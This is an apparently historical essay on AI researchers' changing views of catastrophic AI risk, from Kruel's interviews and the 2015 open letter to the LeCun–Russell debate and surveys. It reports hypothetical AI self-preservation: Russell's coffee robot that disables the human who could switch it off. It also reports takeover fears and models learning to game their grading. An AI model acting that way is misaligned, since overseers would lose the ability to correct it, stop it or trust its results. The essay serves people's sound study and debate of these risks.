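The median date of 2035 probably overstates how close the field thought human-level AI was. It leaves out people who gave no dates, several of whom thought it was very far off. Leo Pape, for example, expected it to take at least several hundred years, and John Tromp thought it would not happen in his lifetime and refused to look further ahead. AGI researchers were also overrepresented, and the ones who answered Kruel tended to give early dates. They were a tiny part of the field in 2011, but AI Impacts counted 10 of them among the 27 respondents it classified, along with 13 other AI researchers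 and 4 people from outside AI research. Legg's median was 2028 and Demski's was 2027. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI as a discipline, gave 2050, and Korb gave 2200.

Kruel chose interviewees by fame, citations and academic rank, by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and by taking suggestions from LessWrong. He interviewed Demski because a LessWrong contributor found it frightening that someone so capable was working on a self-improving AI. This is a reasonable way to find interesting people, but the 37 interviewees are not a representative sample of any group.

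#### Complaints about the wording

LessWrong readers were among the harshest critics of the interviews. In the comments on Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, a reader who was evidently Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher, warned that questions phrased this way could "make the marginal researcher less receptive to serious arguments". Others complained that the phrase "human-level intelligence" made experts think of humanlike robots from science fiction. One question asked whether a machine with "a 100 GB Internet connection" could become vastly superhuman within hours. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called that question "rather silly". Another reader called Kruel's email "a wacky letter". Kruel replied that nobody could ask many researchers about this subject "without sounding a bit wacky".

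An editor of LessWrong's wiki added the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" to the description of Kruel's interview series. Kruel objected that he had twice asked readers to improve the questions and had changed them both times. The history of LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* records this exchange. In the later set of questions, he replaced "badly done AI" with a neutral phrase and explained what he meant by human-level ability.

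His covering email, which LessWrong reproduces, may have influenced the answers as much as his questions did. In it, he introduced himself as an informal interviewer for a community blog and listed the people who had already answered. Some recipients read those earlier answers before writing their own. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes, so their dismissals are not independent.

The more serious complaint was that the experts were rejecting an argument the community had not made. Hayes wrote that a superintelligent machine need have "no emotional stance" towards people, and so he saw no danger in it. A LessWrong reader replied that this was exactly what "unfriendly" meant, since the community feared indifferent machines as well as hostile ones. Bentley thought it "extremely unlikely" that an AI would become self-aware and take over the world as in films, but the community was not claiming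 that either. He saw danger only in "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident", which was much closer to what the community feared.

The email's eccentric tone probably lowered the estimates, while the phrase "badly done" may have raised them by building harm into the question. Including so many AGI researchers may also have raised them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the field, but the reasons people gave are still informative.

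#### Putting the problem off

David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, told Kruel he had wondered about these questions for a long time and was surprised that people were not more concerned. He was not worried himself, because "right now the problems with AI seem so difficult". Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how machines represent knowledge, thought concern was low because the technology was well behind what people had predicted. Both men treated the danger as a problem for later, and neither said the argument was wrong.

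Nilsson told Kruel that awareness of the risks was lower than it should be, and that funding for safety work should increase slightly at first and then grow as AGI came closer. He held this view even though he put the chance of extinction at only one in ten thousand. Finin and Rohrer gave higher estimates but saw no need to spend more.

With the first set of interviews, Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies from experts who had declined or did not want their answers published. One expert said they were a roboticist "and not a futurist". Another said their employer did not allow such interviews. A third felt too poorly informed to express a firm opinion publicly but added, "Of course in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming!" The third reply fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that researchers' published views left out some of what they thought, though feeling poorly informed is also an honest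 reason to keep quiet.

Legg, who had by then co-founded DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He thought the main obstacle to work on the risk was cultural, and that serious study of it would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes.

### Selman on what changed by about 2014

Selman, the panel's co-chair, later described a change much like the one Legg expected. He described it in slides for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The slides are undated, but he was looking back over five years, which places them close to the institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

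According to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, the panel had generally felt that developments needed careful study but not urgent action. Its members found the warnings coming from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that another system would identify what was in front of the machine. No system could do this well, and Selman said that even Stanley had driven around "blind". Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect decades of existing methods to the real world. Selman expected this combination to be "a game changer".

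Selman also pointed out that researchers had not expected the change. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them. The ideas turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale new to the field. Selman still saw large gaps, especially in common sense. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but a machine might not.

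All of these reasons concern how soon powerful AI might arrive. Selman did not credit a new argument about machine goals, or say that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had persuaded anyone. If he was right, researchers who had put off worrying about the danger because AI seemed distant were now applying the same reasoning to a nearer date. But "a good fraction" was his personal impression rather than a count, and he was speaking to an audience that wanted to hear of such a change. He also recalled the panel as having found the radical outcomes not urgent, whereas in its 2009 report he and Horvitz had made the stronger claim that they were unlikely.

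Selman found no agreement about what to do. He thought banning autonomous lethal drones was possible, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because the same methods guide weapons and driverless cars. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them. This developed the panel's earlier interest in verification. One of his headings, "Friendly AI by design", used Yudkowsky's old term and had Stuart Russell's name beside it.

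Other mainstream researchers knew the arguments well and still rejected them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from August 2019, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis explained why he disagreed with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about how far greater intelligence brings greater power, how hard it is to design a machine that people can switch off, and how hard it would be to give such a machine safe ethical principles.

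### Gates's interviews in 2022

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, avoided several of Kruel's problems. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them were found through papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The invitations did not mention risk, so people who found the subject silly had no special reason to refuse. Gates (2022) described the method and early results in a talk based on the first 86 interviews, and an analysis of the full set followed.

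Gates asked each researcher when AI might be able to do a chief executive's job, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

Of the researchers interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, but fewer knew the case for catastrophic risk. People who recognised the word "alignment" could not necessarily define it, and Gates found that very few knew the two arguments in detail. Most had not thought about what AI might be like in fifty years. Awareness was higher among people who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which had made AGI an explicit aim.

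Researchers were divided on both arguments, and many were tired of hearing about the Terminator. Gates found more resistance to the argument about switching machines off. The most common replies to it were that designers would not build machines with such incentives and that people or other AI systems would supervise them. Some who rejected the alignment argument expected ordinary progress to solve the problem, or expected testing to catch faults before release. Others answered that humans are not perfectly aligned with each other either.

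Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, and 22 per cent said that it never would. Researchers who accepted either argument were likely to expect AGI. The link was weaker in the other direction, so believing that AGI was coming did not make people accept that it would be dangerous.

When Gates's team contacted the researchers again five or six months after the interviews, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work as a result. One conversation would probably not have moved so many if most had already considered the arguments at length and dismissed them. But Gates believed the risk was real and argued back when people objected, and the researchers may have wanted to be agreeable to someone they had spent an hour with. A lasting effect on beliefs could also be small.

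Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. That proportion is probably too high, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. In 2013, Steinhardt had similarly suggested offering academics well-prepared problems. The other 42 mostly had different priorities and skills, or wanted to see the problem in existing systems first. Many researchers also assumed that governments, companies or somebody else was already taking care of the problem.

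Most of the people Gates spoke to were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe, whereas Horvitz had picked leaders of the field, so comparing the two groups cannot show how opinion changed between 2009 and 2022. The comparison does suggest that knowledge of the argument was uneven, and that a discussion among 25 leading researchers did little to inform people who joined the field later.

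### Ignorance and dismissal

The claim that researchers had not thought about catastrophic risk is wrong about the panel's members and about several of Kruel's respondents. It is probably right about many less prominent researchers in the 2000s. If few conference authors knew the arguments in 2022, after years of public discussion, it is unlikely that more knew them in 2005.

The claim that researchers who had thought about catastrophic risk dismissed it has better support, at least for the years around 2010. The panel is the clearest case, since its members considered the intelligence explosion and were unpersuaded. They may have been wrong, but they knew of the idea, so changing their minds would have taken a better argument rather than more publicity. Hayes and Bentley, however, were dismissing a story about hostile or self-aware machines, and Plaisted was only postponing the question.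 To say that all of them rejected the safety community's case overstates how widely that case had been heard.

Panels and interviews provide less evidence on whether almost nobody worked on the problem. Demski told Kruel that "almost no one is working on safety right now", but he was one student describing a large field. McAllester is the only panel member on record as taking a chain reaction seriously and trying to cause one anyway. Most of his colleagues carried on with their work because they did not expect one.

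## The public argument among researchers

In 2014 the argument about catastrophic risk moved from mailing lists and interview series into newspapers, magazines and open letters. A book by Bostrom gave researchers the full case to argue with, and warnings from a few famous people kept reporters asking about it. Many of the best-known AI researchers who answered said they were not worried. Their reasons varied widely, and a person could accept several of them and still think the danger was real.

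### *Superintelligence* and the famous warnings

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis, and argued that the first superintelligent machine could become powerful enough to decide what happens to everyone else. It would have reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and Omohundro had set out a version of it in 2008. Much of the rest of the book covers ways to control such a machine, and Bostrom found weaknesses in most of them.

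Little of this was new to readers of LessWrong. Khatchadourian (2015) wrote in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that Bostrom's contribution was to impose "the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas". This mattered because Goertzel had complained only four years earlier that nobody had written the argument down clearly. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important, and Bostrom's supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, which helped start the environmental movement.

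The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk feared it might be humanity's biggest existential threat, according to The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. A week earlier, he had told an interviewer that he did not want to stop or slow AI because of this concern.

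The writer Ramez Naam, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), objected that none of the three was an AI researcher. That was true, but Hawking had published an article on the danger in spring 2014 with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the field's standard textbook with Norvig.

Russell argued for work on AI risk in terms his colleagues could recognise. In an essay that Scott Alexander quoted in his Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Russell reasoned that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, so researchers should ask what they can do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. He compared AI to nuclear fusion, whose researchers treat containment as one of the main problems of their field. On this view, safety is part of doing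 AI competently, and researchers can work on it without turning against the field.

Russell also credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining how capable machines with the wrong goals could lead to disaster, so the community's arguments reached at least one leading mainstream researcher. Selman, describing the change in sentiment at about the same time, had mentioned only faster progress. Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He did not name them or say how many there were.

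### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

On 2 January 2015, roughly 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute had planned it for at least six months without telling the press, and afterwards would not release a complete list of attendees. The organisers wanted people to talk candidly, and the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) barred anyone from sharing a speaker's statements without permission.

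Some of the talks were about the most extreme possibilities. McMillan (2015) reported in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* that Musk discussed an intelligence explosion. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke about the future of research on making superintelligence safe. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present. He expected that such machines would not be "under our control", and warned that people who build superintelligent machines as slaves will have them as adversaries.

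The open letter that came out of the conference was far milder. More than 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger" or even "risk". Its closest reference to risk is a call for research on "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". It mainly recommends more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories also said there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

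The signatories, who included many leaders of the field, described work on the social benefit of AI as a significant expansion of a field that had so far "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". This is close to the early safety community's claim that almost nobody worked on catastrophic risk.

The signatories included people from nearly every side of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), all signed. So did AAAI's president Tom Dietterich, both chairs of the AAAI panel and all three founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Goertzel also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had already published an essay dismissing the fears.

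The signers did not promise to change their own research, spend any money or hold back any system. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious, both signed the letter. When a reporter asked how much time and money the company spent on guarding against superintelligence, Phoenix's answer amounted to none, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). This was consistent with the letter, which did not ask any company to do such work.

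Selman, who helped write the letter, told Popular Science that part of its purpose was to calm the public. He accepted that people could worry about superintelligence, but said it was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought "a few people" should work on it. He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in ways nobody anticipated. In slides for the same institute, he described a marked change in sentiment among researchers. Both statements can be true if researchers had begun to take the subject seriously but still didn't fear it, but the difference in tone suggests that he was adjusting to his audience.

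Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the Future of Life Institute's founders, was alarmed that the press had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants and warned that civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. Popular Science then conceded that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

### The objection that human-level AI is far off

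Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted remark in the dispute. He told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in a few centuries, he said, but nobody could work on it productively yet. He accepted that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Ng had served on the AAAI panel, so he had known about the idea of an intelligence explosion since at least 2009.

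In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016), Etzioni said the existential risks were "decades away if not centuries away". When asked about the next thousand years, he said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom the human race. That autumn he published an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He cited a poll of AAAI fellows, most of whom expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

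Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive and used their answers to draw a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had in effect counted him among those who saw no threat. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than most surveyed experts did, and had written that his argument did not depend on humanity being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change that are more than 25 years away.

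This refutes Etzioni's inference but only partly answers Ng, who complained that he did not know how to do anything useful so early. Russell and his co-authors on the letter thought they did know, and had attached a document full of research topics. The Mars comparison also depends on the problem building up slowly and visibly, as a population does. If machines improved very quickly once they reached a certain level, people who waited until the danger was pressing would have little time to study it.

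### The objection that no path leads there

Ng and Etzioni thought human-level AI was distant and saw no way to reach it with existing methods. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng noted that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from programs trained on examples that people had labelled, and that the supply of these examples was limited. He also said that translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people did. He concluded that people must learn in some very different way.

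Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams entered, but none scored above 60 per cent, even on multiple-choice questions alone. In a 2016 talk covered by GeekWire, Etzioni called AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, "nothing more than a fancy calculator".

Bengio held a similar view at the time. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that machines do improve themselves, but very slowly and in narrow ways, by working through millions of examples. He said he would credit a machine with understanding language when it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and added that researchers were "still far from that".

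Dafoe and Russell replied with the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they usually are. In AI before 2012, there were more examples of experts expecting too much than too little.

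The sceptics' specific evidence, however, soon went out of date. In 2019 Aristo, a program from Etzioni's own institute, correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam. A few years later, ordinary chatbots could do roughly what Bengio had described. His objection to self-improvement has also weakened, since AI systems now write much of the code for new ones. These developments don't prove that the danger is real, but the claim that "there is no path" no longer justifies the confidence it did in 2015.

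### The objection that machines have no drive to dominate

In a December 2014 essay, Etzioni accused the alarmists of confusing intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting an AI to start pursuing its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations (excerpted in University of Washington CSE, *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

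LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador developed the point in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our own ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They noted that orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. They also argued that because AI systems did not evolve, they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

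This is a persuasive answer to *The Terminator*, but Bostrom and Russell had made a different argument. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied by restating it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, which is probably the best record of leading researchers arguing directly about the community's central claim.

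Russell described a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human intervenes is 1 per cent, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing is the better choice whenever that chance is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct.

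Zador objected that pressing would be risky because real people would retaliate. If there were a 5 per cent chance that somebody destroyed the robot in response before it delivered the coffee, pressing would be worth only 0.95 and the robot should leave the human alone. LeCun's remedy, a "safeguard" term in the robot's objective, has a similar effect, since any penalty above 0.01 for harming people would make the robot spare the human. Russell replied that they were changing the problem and then complaining that the answer had changed. Zador also suggested that a robot with unlimited powers could put a force field around its off switch, and Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent.

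LeCun insisted that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in "a fantasy world" where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would be stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He argued that cars without brakes would kill people too, but engineers put brakes in cars. If the safeguards failed, he thought people could correct the objective, physically attack the machine, or build another machine specialised in defeating it.

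By this stage nobody was really disputing the arithmetic of the coffee robot. The participants disagreed about whether designers would get the objective right, or could fix it in time. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell seized on this as a case of engineers who were not stupid putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because a side effect had appeared and the company had dealt with it. He suggested they could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct, since existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell had already offered climate change as a counterexample,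 since nobody founded an oil company to damage the climate.

Bengio tried to mediate, and said the two sides differed in their tolerance for risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell might not. Bengio was unsure whether people could solve it, and worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He also objected to LeCun's suggestion that one AI could set the objectives of another, much as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces fake images and a second, the judge, learns to spot them. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that stops learning does not work properly.

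LeCun complained that the researchers were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they didn't have even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. He was right that almost no AI system in 2019 could devise new strategies in the real world, but companies now sell agents that do so for hours at a time.

The exchange shows that LeCun understood the actual argument for catastrophic risk, since he stated it correctly in the thread and rejected it. Hayes and Bentley, in Kruel's interviews, had instead dismissed a story about hostile or self-aware machines, and *Don't Fear the Terminator* mostly did the same.

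### The objection that alarm does harm

The sceptics also thought that talking about catastrophe was damaging, whether or not the risk was real. LeCun, with the AI winters in mind, wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Fear of superintelligence is a kind of hype, since it assumes that AI is about to become enormously powerful. Etzioni worried that unjustified fears would lead people to constrain AI and so lose advances that could save lives.

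Ng and Etzioni also argued that catastrophic risk drew attention away from more urgent problems, especially job losses. Etzioni also named autonomous weapons and discrimination in lending. Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders "to misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no examples. Semafor reported that a *Nature* editorial repeated the complaint after chatbots became popular, listing biased decisions and facial recognition among the neglected harms.

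Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's worry about lost benefits to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. Bostrom had in fact predicted wonderful results if people succeeded in controlling AI. Dafoe and Russell said less about distraction. Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others is partly an empirical question. The letter's research priorities included both near-term and long-term topics in an attempt to avoid choosing between them.

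In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said time would tell on the arguments.

Whether talk of AI risk would hurt the field's funding or distract from AI's effect on jobs has no bearing on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A researcher might privately think the risk serious and still keep quiet to protect funding, and another might play it down because jobs seemed more urgent. It is therefore often hard to tell whether a prominent scientist who told a reporter in 2015 that worry about AI was misplaced doubted the danger, wanted to protect funding, or thought jobs mattered more.

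### Alexander's list

By the spring of 2015, journalists usually reported that celebrities feared AI and real researchers did not. Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been interested in AI risk since about 2007, published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that May to show that this was false. He complained that articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and listed researchers who were concerned about the risk.

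He considered only full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". His list had ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good. Staff at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute helped him with it.

Because his criteria used "and/or", the researchers he listed varied in how clearly they had warned of catastrophe. Russell plainly feared one, and McAllester had called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Legg, Omohundro and Sutton also described serious dangers, as did the blurb of a forthcoming book by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. The other four are weaker evidence of concern. Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Marcus Hutter wrote mainly about what a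 society of artificial minds would be like. Schmidhuber said on Reddit that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" and moved on to his own research. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, took the singularity seriously after reading Kurzweil and expected it perhaps within 20 to 30 years, but declined to say much about whether it would be good or bad.

Alexander thought the sceptics and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed on a good deal. As he read them, the sceptics kept making two points, that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. The movement's leaders agreed with both. He thought each side wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic. He quoted LeCun, who had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish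 guidelines", and Horvitz, who thought the stakes high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Two days later, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, welcomed the conclusion and summed it up as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good.

This was a shrewd reading of what people were asking for in 2015, and it explains how LeCun and Yudkowsky could sign the same letter, but it is less convincing as a description of what they believed. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in five can both want a dozen people to study it, because a dozen salaries are a small expense relative to either risk. They will disagree once precautions require much more. Russell wanted control to become one of the central problems of AI, while Selman wanted a few people to work on it.

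Ng does not fit Alexander's account even on research. He told an audience in 2016 that he did not object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

Alexander was aware of some of this. He wrote that there were serious differences about how urgently to act, and that these depended on whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it or would lose control too quickly. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most researchers with opinions on the subject understood the second possibility. One of the experts in Naam's post had offered the reassurance that smart computers "won't create their own goals". This does not address Bostrom's argument, because a machine can do great damage with a goal that people gave it.

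In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Russell and Bengio signed it. Ng and LeCun opposed it in a public conversation. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records Ng saying that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a blanket pause, and LeCun agreeing. All four still supported safety research, but they disagreed about a measure that would have slowed capability research.

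### Names, signatures and the profession

Alexander's list refuted the claim that no real expert was worried, though Russell alone would have been enough for that. The list cannot show what share of the field agreed with Alexander, because he searched for people with a particular opinion and stopped when he had enough of them. The articles he was answering cannot show this either. Popular Science's writer said that he had chosen his researchers for their experience and not for their views, but he interviewed only a handful. He wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but he gave no count.

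Another of Alexander's readers' objections was that people who join AI may be those who already believe in superintelligence, just as astrophysicists seem unusually hopeful about life on Mars, perhaps because hopeful people become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that people can't dismiss researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. That seems right, though such selection would still be a reason to give less weight to researchers' early dates for human-level AI.

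Large signature totals are not much more informative than short lists. The 2015 letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute's page later showed more than 11,000. The institute (2016) checked email addresses and filtered out spam and duplicates, so the signatories were probably real people, but not necessarily AI researchers. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the letter and declined to sign. A July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies is easier to interpret, if only because it is clear who could sign.

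Famous names do provide good evidence of how respectable the subject had become. In 2006 Yudkowsky had thought that precautions against superhuman machines were too embarrassing for researchers to discuss. In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference, eight years after the society had set up a panel without any members from his institute. A scientific society could now put the subject on its programme, though the invitation was not an endorsement, as the fellow who compared Bostrom to Trump made clear.

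The Asilomar principles of January 2017 went further in substance than the 2015 letter. The Future of Life Institute held another conference, at the California site where the AAAI panel had met, and adopted the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One called for planning against risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Another called for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and a third for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Many researchers who would not have accepted this wording in the 2015 letter may still have found the principles easy to sign, because anyone who thought the expected impact was tiny could comply with the first one by doing almost nothing. The 90 per cent threshold also applied only to people the institute had invited.

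### From the 2023 statement to the Hinton Lectures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it, and all three had also signed the 2015 letter. Because the same people signed both, the two texts show how the wording they endorsed changed, from avoiding "potential pitfalls" to mitigating the risk of "extinction". The statement did not commit them to any particular policy or give a probability.

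Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Bengio, who in 2016 had worried more about misuse than about takeover, likewise said he had sharply shortened his estimate of the time left. Both men had known the argument for years, and they mainly reported changing their view of how soon it would matter. This fits what Selman had said about his colleagues in 2015.

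LeCun disagreed with them. He dismissed existential fears as "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and argued publicly with the two colleagues who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him. All three had worked on the same ideas for decades and had equally good access to the evidence, but they reached opposite conclusions, so expertise in deep learning does not settle the matter.

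The warnings have since become more urgent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano told the same audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason is a fear that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That fear bears directly on LeCun's 2019 expectation that people would train machines to behave well by adjusting their objectives.

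## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can estimate what share of AI researchers thought that advanced AI might be catastrophic, which lists of names and signatures cannot. Respondents are not chosen for their opinions and all answer the same question, and repeating the survey later may show whether opinion has moved. AI Impacts has published the results of three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent each time. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from about half to 70 per cent.

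Both figures come from the minority of invited researchers who chose to answer, and both depend on how the survey's authors worded the question.

### Polls before 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom quote his brief account in a paper about their own survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Michie asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many people answered, and some may never have considered the subject. Still, about half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk, 28 years before the Singularity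 Institute was founded.

Another poll dates from 2006, during the decade when the early safety community was making its complaint. At a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers gave the audience electronic voting devices. The audience included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". People who believed either answer had little reason to spend their careers on controlling such a machine.

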